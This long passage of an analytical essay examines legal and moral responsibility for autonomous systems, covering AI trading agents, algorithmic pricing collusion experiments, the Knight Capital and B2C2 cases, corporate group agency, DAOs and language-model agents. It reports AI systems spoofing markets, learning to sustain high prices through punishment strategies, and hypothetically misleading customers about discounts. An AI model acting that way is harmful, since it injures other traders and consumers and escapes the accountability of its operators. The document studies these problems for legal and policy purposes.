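The case against Coscia depended on a person having asked for the cancellation rules. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, imagine a case in which nobody asks for spoofing. A small firm uses an AI agent to trade when its staff are unavailable, and tells it to maximise returns and obey securities law. Unknown to the firm, the agent's programming includes a version of the federal code from before 2010, when Congress explicitly banned spoofing. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale.

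Peterson and Nolette, both practising lawyers, think prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone. The staff were negligent at worst, and negligence isn't enough for this crime. The constitutional right to due process generally prevents courts from imprisoning people for acts they didn't commit, order, assist or know about. A company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. Even if a court treated the agent as capable of intent, its workings might be too opaque to reveal any.

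The last argument is too pessimistic, because courts already infer intent from conduct, as the Seventh Circuit did from Coscia's trading records, and tests in a simulated market can show what a policy aims at even if no one understands its internal workings. The harder problem is that a policy's aim is not any employee's intention. A firm that first learns of the spoofing from a regulator may therefore have no one with the required intent, though a firm that ignored its own test results would be in a weaker position.

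Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil law, where failing to train or restrict an agent properly could be enough for liability. They also suggest that legislatures could reduce the mental element of some crimes to negligence or remove it. Another option is to extend the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which already makes officers strictly liable for misdemeanours under federal food and drug law. Under a negligence standard, courts would be more likely to ask which tests a careful firm would have run. Strict liability would avoid that question, but an officer could then be punished even if the firm had run all those tests.

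### Learning to keep prices high

Spoofing involves a recognisable act, but learning programs can also harm customers when each one merely sets its own price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Two simulated firms sold competing products, and a program set the price for each. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

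Each program chose from 15 prices and could see both prices from the previous period. This gave 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of a situation and a price. For each combination, the program stored an estimate of the profit that would follow, counting later profits for slightly less. After every period it updated one estimate. With the settings used in the main experiment, the formula was:

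new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

For example, if the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate for the next situation is 5.4, the new estimate is about 5.06. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is monopoly profit. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and the average was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

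The researchers tested whether prices were high simply because the programs had failed to discover that undercutting was profitable. Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then rose again, in most cases returning to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the program's discounted profits by 3–4%.

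After a small forced price cut, both programs then charged even less than the forced price. This makes sense as a punishment but would be odd if prices were just drifting back to their usual level. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a rival, earned little more than competitive profits. When the weight on future profits was 0.35 instead of 0.95, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for about 12 of those 16 percentage points.

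In terms of the adaptation test, the forced price cut changed one outcome but none of the rules. The rival responded without changing its policy, which already prescribed a low price after a competitor's cut. The evidence of adaptation comes from comparing the experiments, because the programs learned different policies when punishment was impossible or future profits mattered less. Two fixed policies can still keep prices high after learning ends.

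The experiment was a limited guide to real markets. With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. In the main experiment, each program's policy was the best response to the other's in only about half of the sessions, although the losses from imperfect responses were small.

More recent work has reduced the time needed. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer kind of algorithm that can set any price instead of choosing from a list. It could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. If prices change once a minute, that is about five weeks, compared with more than a year and a half for 850,000 periods. But the learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 95% in the earlier study, which counts price cuts rather than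 simulations, but it suggests that high prices don't always result from an effective threat.

### Collusion between traders

Financial markets differ from shops because traders profit from information. Suppose two traders know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 103. Each unit they buy raises the price by 0.01, and both pay the final price.

| Units bought by each trader | Final price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
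|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 102.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 and 75 | 101.50 | 112.50 | 112.50 |
| 110 and 75 | 101.85 | 126.50 | 86.25 |

Both traders do better if both hold back, but each can gain in the short term by buying more. Holding back also keeps the price further from the asset's true value, which makes the price less useful to everyone else.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a more detailed version of this market. Q-learning programs acted as the informed traders, alongside "noise" traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who trade on an asset's long-term value and ignore news. A market maker set the price after seeing the total orders but couldn't tell which came from informed traders. The programs received the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price. In two different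 ways, they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition.

In the first route to collusion, the programs base their trading on how the last price responded to news. If it moved only moderately, they trade cautiously. If it moved sharply, which suggests that somebody traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while. As they learn, aggressive trading looks best at first, while the others are choosing at random, but becomes less profitable once everyone does it. Through occasional experiments, the programs then find that cautious trading is profitable after moderate price moves. Cautious trading leads to more moderate moves, so the pattern reinforces itself. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

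They call the second route "artificial stupidity". It comes from a bias in learning, which a simplified example can illustrate. Suppose an aggressive trade either gains 5 or loses 3, with equal chances, while a cautious trade always gains 0.8. The aggressive trade is better on average, with a gain of 1. A program starts with the correct estimates, always chooses the trade with the higher estimate, and averages its old estimate with each new result:

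- If the first aggressive trade loses, its estimate falls from 1 to −1. The program switches to cautious trades and never discovers that it was unlucky.
- If the first aggressive trade wins, its estimate rises to 3, so the program tries again. A loss on the second trade reduces the estimate to 0, and the program switches.

A longer winning streak only delays the switch. The program keeps using trades it overestimates, so it corrects those estimates, but it does not correct estimates that are too low. In the simulated market, the large losses occur when noise traders happen to trade in the same direction as the program and move the price against it. Random experiments could correct the error, but the programs experiment less over time.

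| | Warning from the price | Bias in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appeared | Little noise and many investors who ignore news | A lot of noise, or few investors who ignore news |
| Effect of reducing noise | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of valuing future profits more | More collusion | Little change |
| Effect of having fewer informed traders | More collusion | More collusion |

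### Strategy or learning error

Researchers disagree about whether the second route counts as collusion. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. In an earlier experiment, programs with no memory or foresight restricted output even more than programs with both, but Calvano and colleagues doubt that this was more than a failure to learn. They also expect firms to drop programs that perform badly, so such failures should matter less to regulators.

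Dou and colleagues accept that the learning bias may not be collusion in this sense, but find that it harms the market in much the same way. Whichever route the programs took, more collusion made trading harder, prices less informative and mispricing greater. Their result also weakens the argument that firms would replace bad learners. If all the programs have the same bias, they all earn more than they would under competition, so their owners may see no reason to replace them.

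Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". To collude is to make a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say that their programs had no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strong as a point about law, because American antitrust enforcement looks for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, but other traders lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

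A tester could distinguish the two routes by making one program retry aggressive trades many times while its rivals keep their policies. If the program had avoided these trades because of bias, they should prove profitable and it should start making them. They should prove unprofitable if it had avoided them because of punishment. Only the second result would suggest that the program trades cautiously because of how its rivals would react, and even that would not show that the programs' owners had agreed on anything.

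The problem can also arise among market makers, which earn the spread between the prices at which they buy and sell. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes an experiment by Cont and Xiong in which learning programs acted as competing market makers and settled on spreads above the competitive level.

### What the programmer knew

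If a program's behaviour surprises everyone at the firm, a court has to decide whose knowledge matters, and at what time. The judges in the B2C2 case disagreed about this. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal asked whether Boonen, when he set the default price of 10 Bitcoin, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

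A programmer counts as knowing of a mistake if they had that type of mistake in mind and designed the program to exploit it, even if they did not foresee the exact mistake. Knowledge gained later also counts if the programmer, or whoever runs the program, learns of a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it. Wilful blindness, meaning deliberately ignoring the obvious, counts as actual knowledge.

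Boonen knew that his program might have to use the default price, but he thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered that the exchange might force borrowers to buy. The trial judge found that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". The majority held that the email came too late to show what he knew before the trades, and that someone who had planned to exploit a failure would be unlikely to have reported it.

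Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Any such trader would have seen at once that the price resulted from a fundamental error, as Boonen's email showed. Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, because B2C2 would have lost only a windfall and no third party had relied on the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority considered a similar test artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without human review and had not reserved a right to check the results.

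The majority limited its approach to deterministic programs, and the trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that might be said to have minds of their own. If a retrained program had produced the price of 10 Bitcoin, nobody would have chosen that number. A court could still ask why the engineers chose the reward and the limits, and what the firm learned before the trades. What the firm learned may matter more, because logs and test results can show when it found out what its program was doing.

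Mance's test is easier to apply to a learning program because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the price. However, it helps only when the error is obvious, so it probably wouldn't cover a program that had learned to overcharge by 2%.

### Failed controls and the duties of trading firms

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have "reasonably designed" risk controls, so the SEC did not need to show that anyone at Knight knew of the fault or intended the trades. The case, the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, was about the controls Knight had failed to build.

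The failure began with a reused setting. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in its router. In 2005 it moved the part that counted completed shares and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that used Power Peg's old on/off setting. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the reused setting activated Power Peg on that server, and it kept sending orders because the count of completed shares no longer worked.

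The SEC identified several missing controls. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, although each customer order led to almost 19,000 trades on average. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the router did not stop when the account exceeded it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people to notice problems, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

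Under the market access rule, a broker must have:

- controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits
- controls that ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements
- regular reviews of whether the controls work
- a certification by the chief executive that they comply with the rule.

Since 2018, the European Union's MiFID II directive has required firms that trade by algorithm to set limits, test their systems and notify regulators. Its detailed rules also require firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

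Limits on orders would have stopped Knight's router, but they are poorly suited to catching spoofing or collusion, where every order may be within the limits. The duty to ensure regulatory compliance also covers these. To meet it, a firm could run each retrained program in a simulated market where other traders ignore large cancelled orders, and investigate if the program stops posting them. The European rules require a firm to test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, so a firm that retrains every weekend has to decide whether each new policy is a substantial update. It could run the old and new policies in the same simulated markets and do full testing if their orders differ markedly.

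## Corporations

The SEC brought its case against Knight Capital over the 2012 losses, rather than against the technician who missed a server or the staff who received the 97 emails. Calling Knight responsible may be shorthand for a judgement about people who worked there, or it may be literally true, if a firm can be a group agent, an organised collective that forms and acts on its own attitudes.

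### The internal decision structure

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that corporations act for reasons of their own because each has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of an organisation chart, which lists the firm's posts and who answers to whom, and rules for recognising which decisions count as the firm's. For example, a decision to close a factory might count only if it fits the firm's stated policy and a majority of the board votes for it.

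French relied on Davidson's idea that an event can be intentional under some descriptions and not others. A director who raises a hand at a board meeting may be trying to please the chair. Under the firm's rules, the same movement is also part of a decision to close a factory in order to cut costs. The firm can therefore have a reason that several of the voting directors did not share.

French concluded that corporations belong to the moral community, with the usual rights and duties of its members. That goes beyond what his argument supports, because a decision structure identifies which decisions are the firm's, but the managers might still supply every belief and goal behind those decisions. List and Pettit tried to show that managers cannot always do this.

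### Three directors and a recall

Suppose a bicycle maker's board has to decide whether to recall a model with a brake fault. The three directors agree that the firm should recall it if and only if the fault is dangerous and the replacement part works.

| | Is the fault dangerous? | Does the new part work? | Recall the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
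| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

A cleverer voting rule does not solve it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are connected in this way, no procedure can do all of the following:

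- accept any consistent set of views that the members might hold
- give every member the same weight
- settle each question by the same rule, looking only at the members' views on that question
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

The board has to give up at least one of these. If it votes on the two premises and derives the conclusion, the firm recalls the bicycles although two of its three directors oppose the recall. If it votes only on the recall, the bicycles stay on the road and the firm takes no position on why. The directors' opinions are the same either way, so the difference comes from the procedure.

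If a recall depends on three premises and each of three directors rejects a different one, every director will oppose the recall. But a majority accepts each premise, so a board that derives its decision from the votes on the premises will order the recall.

The firm's positions need to be consistent because others rely on what it says. It may have to tell a regulator that the fault is dangerous, tell its suppliers that the new part works, and then explain why it isn't using the part. It therefore needs a position on the recall that fits its other positions, even if most directors disagree. The firm's attitudes depend entirely on the directors' votes and the procedure, but nobody could work out its view of the recall just by asking each director about the recall. In this limited sense, the firm's attitudes are not reducible to its members'.

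Members can also exploit the procedure. If the board votes on premises, Director B can prevent the recall by voting that the fault is harmless. The minutes then record a belief that most directors do not hold. Some critics conclude that such manoeuvres explain a group's behaviour better than the view that the group is an agent. That may be right about a small board whose members know how the others will vote, and it is a good reason to read directors' emails as well as the minutes. However, the firm still acts on the false record, so its position differs from what most of its members think.

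### Recognising a group agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that some organised groups are intentional agents, as people are. For example, a bicycle maker's adopted findings can serve as its beliefs and its targets as its desires, and its staff can act on the two together.

The argument that firms really are agents applies List's realist reading of the intentional stance. Social scientists cannot explain what some organised groups do without treating them as agents, which is a provisional reason to believe that they are agents. For example, economists explain firms as profit-maximisers, and List remarks that a firm may fit that description better than any human does. The argument does not extend to pedestrians in a street, who have no common organisation, and acting together is not enough to make striking workers an agent. A group whose members disagree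 can still count as an agent, provided that outsiders need to treat the whole group as one to explain what it does.

Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. The discursive dilemma suggests why a group has to construct its voice. A spokesperson who reported the majority view on every question would eventually announce something incoherent, and nobody could hold the group to it. An investigator can look for evidence of these elements in ordinary records that show who may sign contracts and whether the firm keeps promises that its current managers dislike.

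These criteria are more useful for identifying which kinds of group count as agents than for deciding whether a particular group does. Economists usefully treat firms as profit-maximisers, but this does not show that the firm under investigation responds to anything.

### Who changes the price?

The adaptation test can be run on a single firm. Suppose a company makes a bicycle lock for 60 and sells it for 100, and its customers then become more sensitive to price. The figures below are per 100 people who look at the lock.

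| | Price of 100 | Price of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50 buy, profit 2,000 | 70 buy, profit 1,400 |
| After the change | 20 buy, profit 800 | 65 buy, profit 1,300 |

If the company cuts its price to 80 because of the effect on profit, it passes. But the company includes pricing software and managers who can override it, and either might have adapted. To find out which did, a tester could repeat the change in two sets of shops. In one set, the software keeps recommending 100 and the managers can set a different price. In the other, the software can learn and the managers are not allowed to change anything.

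| Does the price fall with the software frozen? | Does it fall with the managers' hands tied? | What can adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The managers |
| No | Yes | The software |
| Yes | Yes | Either one alone |
| No | No | Neither alone, but perhaps both together |

In the third row, freezing the software makes no difference, and neither does restraining the managers, so someone who ran only one of these tests could wrongly conclude that the part they tested is irrelevant. The fourth row might occur because the software notices the change but only the managers can lower its minimum price. In that case, the system that adapts includes both the software and the managers.

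Two more experiments are needed to distinguish the firm from its particular managers. In the first, other competent people take over the same posts with the same information, rules and targets. If the price falls to 80 whoever holds the posts, the organisation explains the cut better than anyone's personality does. In the second, the managers stay, but the company's target changes from profit to the number of locks sold. They should then cut the price to 80 in the original market, because 70 people would buy instead of 50.

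If both experiments succeed, the managers still did the adapting, but for the firm's purpose. If the price falls only under one manager, the firm's purpose explains little, and an inquiry should focus on that person.

### Fitness to be held responsible

The bicycle maker's board faces a morally significant choice, which List and Pettit require of any agent that is fit to be held responsible. The board can also judge its options, because it can commission brake tests and its directors can put the moral question on the agenda and vote on it.

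The account also requires control, which is the disputed condition because a firm does nothing unless some person does it. Pettit compares a firm's actions to water boiling in a sealed flask. One particular molecule cracks the glass, but the heat of the water makes it almost certain that some molecule will. Similarly, one clerk posts the recall letters, but the firm's procedures make it almost certain that someone will. Pettit holds that both the clerk and the firm have control, in different ways.

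The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argues that only a corporation's members can deserve blame for its acts. In his view, an act originates in whoever formed the intention and carried it out through bodily movements under their own direct control. A corporation has no mind to form an intention and no body to move, so its acts originate in its members, even if people speak as if the firm had intentions. Punishing the firm as well would make some innocent members suffer for what others did.

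The recall that every director opposes is hard to explain on Velasquez's account. No director intended it, and the clerk who posted the letters intended only to follow instructions. Velasquez could answer that the directors intended to abide by the procedure, which is true and makes them answerable for having chosen it. But the positions the firm had adopted on the three premises explain why it recalled the bicycles, and the directors' intention to follow the procedure does not. Velasquez's account fits much better when a chief executive forces through a fraud that any successor would have refused. The experiment with replacement managers helps to distinguish the two kinds of case.

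Pettit also argues, on practical grounds, that blaming only individuals would sometimes leave nobody to blame, because employees may be blamelessly ignorant of how their work contributes to a harm. People could then set up firms to exploit this. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reply that a bad outcome does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. They add that people who set up a firm to escape blame are responsible for doing so. The first reply is right, and it applies to every responsibility gap. The second covers people who avoid blame deliberately, but not firms that grow slowly until nobody understands the whole operation.

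They also argue that a firm has an excuse whenever its members are to blame, because it could not reject their input, much like a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist controls. The comparison is weak because the neuroscientist is a separate person, while directors acting in their posts are part of how the firm makes decisions. Their part in those decisions does not excuse the firm, just as a murderer is not excused because his own neurons left him no choice.

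In another of their examples, a mafia boss plans to shoot a rival at a wedding, but the boss's toddler shoots him dead first, with a real gun that everyone took for a toy. The boss wanted the death and a member of the family caused it, yet the boss did not murder anyone. Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that defenders of corporate responsibility must show both that a firm had certain attitudes and how those attitudes led to the harm. The experiment that changes the firm's target but keeps its managers is one way to do this, since it tests whether the target affects what people in the firm do.

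### From corporations to AI systems

Several legal scholars have argued that if the law can punish a corporation, which isn't human, it could punish an AI system too. List makes the comparison more carefully, arguing that firms and some AI systems can both be intentional agents, so an agent need not be human. A firm that also meets the conditions for moral agency can bear responsibility, and so could an AI system that met them. List also suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence.

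List's proposal covers systems that make high-stakes decisions fairly independently, such as a driverless car in traffic, but not an automated train in a tunnel. Under the proposal, regulators would permit such systems only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking quality. It also argues that liability transfers can plausibly fill responsibility gaps only if there is a separate justification for holding the group responsible. If so, List's liability option depends on the dispute about corporations and cannot help to settle it.

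Bhargava and Velasquez think the comparison between corporations and AI systems fails, because corporations consist of people and act through them, while AI systems do neither. They review the usual arguments for and against blaming corporations and find that most depend on this difference.

| Consideration | For a corporation | For an AI system, according to Bhargava and Velasquez |
|---|---|---|
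| Deterrence | Shareholders who fear a penalty may put checks on managers | The system has no members to deter |
| Harm to the innocent | Cleaners, customers and shareholders may bear part of the penalty | The system has no members to harm |
| Individuals who escape blame | The employees who carried out the act may go unpunished | No person carried out the act |

The difference is smaller than the right-hand column suggests. Switching off a trading program costs its owner money, which may deter the owner and hurt innocent customers. People also approve, supervise and restart many automated systems. Some AI systems also have parts that are agents. For example, an actor-critic learner contains two by the adaptation test.

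They also imagine a racist programmer who writes a program for approving mortgages and later gives up racism, while the program goes on discriminating. They argue that if all the members of a racist firm reformed, the firm would change with them. But a firm that used the mortgage program would go on discriminating until one of the reformed members thought to check. An old lending policy can also stay in force after the firm's members have given up the beliefs behind it.

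Their conclusion holds despite these objections, because firms and AI systems differ in a simpler way. A firm can draw on its directors' moral judgement and pay compensation from its assets. An AI system would need moral judgement of its own, and it has no assets unless the law lets it own some. The comparison with corporations therefore removes the objection that only human beings can be agents, but the other conditions for AI responsibility must still be shown separately.

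### When staff leave, firms merge and subsidiaries dissolve

Knight's ownership changed between the losses and the penalty. Investors rescued it with $400 million within a week of the losses, and in July 2013 it merged with GETCO, another trading firm. The SEC's order in October named Knight Capital Americas LLC, which had operated the router and was by then a subsidiary of the merged group. Some of the shareholders who bore the cost of the penalty had therefore not owned any of Knight when the router failed.

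Lawyers track a company through such changes by following the legal person. The group agent depends instead on the company's decision structure, so the legal person and the group agent may not continue together.

| Change | Does the group agent continue? | Who usually answers for earlier harm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave one by one | Yes, if their successors keep the structure, records and targets | The same company |
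| Two companies merge | Often not, since one structure replaces two | The merged company, which takes on the debts of both |
| A company sells its business but keeps its name | Perhaps, under the buyer | The seller, with exceptions |
| A parent company dissolves a subsidiary | No | The subsidiary if a court revives it, or the parent for its own failings |

A company's owners could try to escape liability by having it sell its factory, staff and brand to a new company and pay the proceeds to them, leaving injured customers to sue a company with no assets. American courts therefore generally make the buyer liable in four situations: the buyer agreed to take on the seller's debts, the sale was really a merger, the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or the parties meant to defraud creditors. In the third situation, courts come close to asking whether the group agent still exists, although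 they tend to look for the same owners and directors rather than the same way of making decisions.

In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, a dissolved company can still be sued for at least three years. English courts can restore a dissolved company to the register, with no time limit for personal injury claims, but the restored company may have no money. David Chandler, who worked for a subsidiary of the asbestos company Cape around 1960, learned in 2007 that he had asbestosis. The subsidiary no longer existed and had no insurance covering the disease. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal held the parent company liable because it had taken on its own duty to the subsidiary's workers and knew more about their safety than the subsidiary did.

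A firm can also lose knowledge when employees leave. Suppose the only engineer who knows about a fault retires without recording it. The firm still controls its product and still causes the next accident, but it may no longer foresee that accident. The investigator then has to ask whether a careful firm would have kept a record, because otherwise companies could become less blameworthy by losing information.

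### How law attributes fault to a company

A company can owe compensation without having had any particular state of mind, but many crimes require one. English courts traditionally looked for it in the company's "directing mind and will", meaning its most senior people. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer full price after the cheaper packs ran out. Tesco avoided conviction by blaming the store manager, who was too junior to count as the company.

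This approach favours large firms, where knowledge and decisions are spread over many people. It also has trouble with the bicycle maker's board. If the board votes against the recall and somebody dies, prosecutors cannot rely on Director B's or Director C's beliefs, because neither accepted both premises. Yet the company's own minutes recorded majority findings that the fault was dangerous and that the new part worked.

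American federal courts attribute an employee's acts and intent to the company if the employee was doing their job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court went further and accepted that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported it. Adding up employees' knowledge is easier to justify than adding up their intentions, because innocent plans do not combine into a guilty one.

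Australia's federal criminal code comes closest to French's theory because it lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Strine (2025), in *Governance of Corporate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise starts from the law's general approach to corporate responsibility and leaves others to design rules for particular uses of AI.

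The UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 avoids much of the search for a guilty mind at the top. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation has committed an offence if:

1. an employee, agent, subsidiary or other person who performs services for it commits fraud
2. that person meant to benefit the organisation, or in some cases its clients
3. the organisation did not have reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

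An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three thresholds: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. Prosecutors do not have to show that senior managers knew about the fraud. The organisation can defend itself by proving that its procedures were reasonable, or that it was reasonable to have none. If convicted, it faces an unlimited fine.

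That defence bears on another complaint by Bhargava and Velasquez, that theories of corporate responsibility do not allow for a firm to do harm and be excused. They find it hard to think of an excuse for a firm that isn't really its members' excuse. Reasonable procedures are such an excuse, because they belong to the organisation and can clear it even though the employee who committed the fraud remains guilty. A legal defence does not settle the moral question, but it shows what an excuse for a firm might look like.

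The offence still requires a person to commit fraud. Suppose a company's pricing software learns to give customers false information about discounts, and nobody at the company realises. Fraud requires dishonesty, and the software is not a person who could commit it, so there was no fraud for the company to prevent. If a manager reads the complaints, understands what the software is doing and leaves it running for the profit, prosecutors may be able to prove fraud. Customers may have a remedy even if nobody was dishonest, because consumer law can apply without dishonesty.

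### Organisations run by code

In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), token holders vote on proposals and there is no board. Programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, carry out the results. The programs usually don't change between votes, so any adaptation comes from the voters. A DAO would pass the adaptation test if its token holders changed its fees when customers became more sensitive to price.

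A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) does less well at taking consistent positions as a group. Suppose a DAO has 100 in its treasury and three equal token holders. One wants to spend 60 on security, another wants to spend 60 on advertising, and the third wants to do both and borrow the missing 20. Both payments pass by two votes to one, and borrowing fails by the same margin. A board would notice the conflict and reconsider, but the DAO's code makes whichever payment comes first, and the other fails. A DAO whose holders elect delegates to reconcile proposals is much more like a firm.

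American courts have nevertheless found ways to hold DAOs liable. The founders of bZeroX, which ran a trading platform, handed control of the platform to a DAO in 2021, hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the organisation, by then called Ooki DAO, and served the lawsuit through the help box on its website and a post in its online forum. Nobody appeared in its defence. In 2023 a federal court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, ordered it to pay $643,542 and banned it from trading.

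In a separate case, customers sued in 2022 over a theft of about $55 million that began when a hacker tricked one of the platform's developers. The following year, another federal judge let them argue that the token holders were partners in an ordinary partnership. Each such partner can be liable for the whole debt, so a person with a few tokens who had voted for better security could owe as much as the largest holder. That liability may help the victims, but it doesn't reflect how much control the holder had or what the holder could have foreseen. Since 2024, Wyoming has allowed some nonprofit DAOs to become legal persons, which protects individual holders and gives claimants one party to sue.

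An investigator should find out how the tokens are distributed and who can change the code. If one person holds most of the tokens, the DAO's decisions are that person's decisions. If a few developers keep a key that lets them replace the code, they may have more control than all the voters. If nobody can change the code and the token holders vote on nothing that matters, there is no group agent to examine, and the investigator should turn to the people who wrote and released the code.

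## Language-model agents

The program at the core of a language-model agent usually stays the same while the agent works, like a DAO's code between votes. This program, the language model, takes in a text and continues it. During training, developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it continues text, and they normally freeze the weights before release. The industry calls the model an agent once it has tools, such as a web browser or an email account. When the model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

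### Adapting with frozen weights

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to reschedule late deliveries. The agent can email the warehouse, which works 80% of the time, or fill in a web form, which works 50% of the time. It normally sends an email. A tester then simulates a warehouse that ignores emails. After three emails go unanswered, the agent switches to the form. Its weights haven't changed, but the text it uses to choose its next action now includes three failures.

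Miehling and colleagues call this contextual adaptation. They contrast it with how a robotic gripper adapts, by updating its own settings after dropping things, and with how people adapt, since they can also abandon a whole strategy. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* reports the same kind of adjustment in conversation, where a model used what the other party revealed to guide its later proposals.

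The delivery agent responds to evidence that its own actions have stopped working, unlike a trading program that trades less when prices swing widely, which responds to the state of the market. A sceptic could object that nothing adapted in either case, because the agent's frozen weights already determined what it would do after three failures, just as the trading program follows its existing policy. The difference in what they respond to remains, but a one-line script, "after three failed emails, use the form", would also respond to its own failures. The tester should therefore try changes that no programmer would have listed, such as a form that accepts postcodes only when typed backwards, with this rule given only in an error message. An agent that copes with many such changes has more than a list of fallbacks.

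Under the stricter standard of Kagan and colleagues, a system with memory but fixed rules cannot be an agent. Whether a language model's rule is fixed depends on how the rule is described, as with the thermostat that checks itself at midnight. The rule that leads from the whole text to the next action is fixed, but the rule that leads from the latest message to the next action changes as the text grows. The second description is more useful for judging a single task because it shows what the agent can correct without its developer.

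### Three boundaries

The verdict on the delivery agent depends on how much of the surrounding system the tester includes:

| Boundary | What happens when emails stop working | Adaptation test |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Given the same opening text, it is as likely as before to choose an email | Fails |
| The model with its tools and memory | It switches to the form, and starts with the form tomorrow if it saved a note | Passes, if it switched in order to get parcels delivered |
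| The model with its developer's training process | A later version starts with the form | Passes, if the developer retrained it because of such failures |

A language model alone fails because it receives no information about the change. With tools, it receives the consequences of its actions as text and can adapt. If it keeps no notes, the adaptation ends with the conversation, and it will go back to sending email first the next day.

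Including the developer may also change the goal. A developer who trains the agent on customer ratings is pursuing ratings, and deliveries are only a means to them. The agent's goal may not be deliveries either. The tester can check this by having the warehouse rearrange every late delivery, whether or not anyone asks, and letting the agent learn this. If the agent still sends a request each time, its goal may be to follow its instructions rather than to get parcels delivered.

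### Measuring goal-directedness

The adaptation test gives a yes or a no, but several groups have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how much better a proposed goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does. They model an agent that pursues the goal with some skill and is otherwise as random as possible, then choose the skill level that best predicts the system's behaviour.

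In their example, a mouse can see whether cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time:

- average log probability of its moves, given the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- the same for random guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. In simulations on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, scores fell as the policy became more random. They also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

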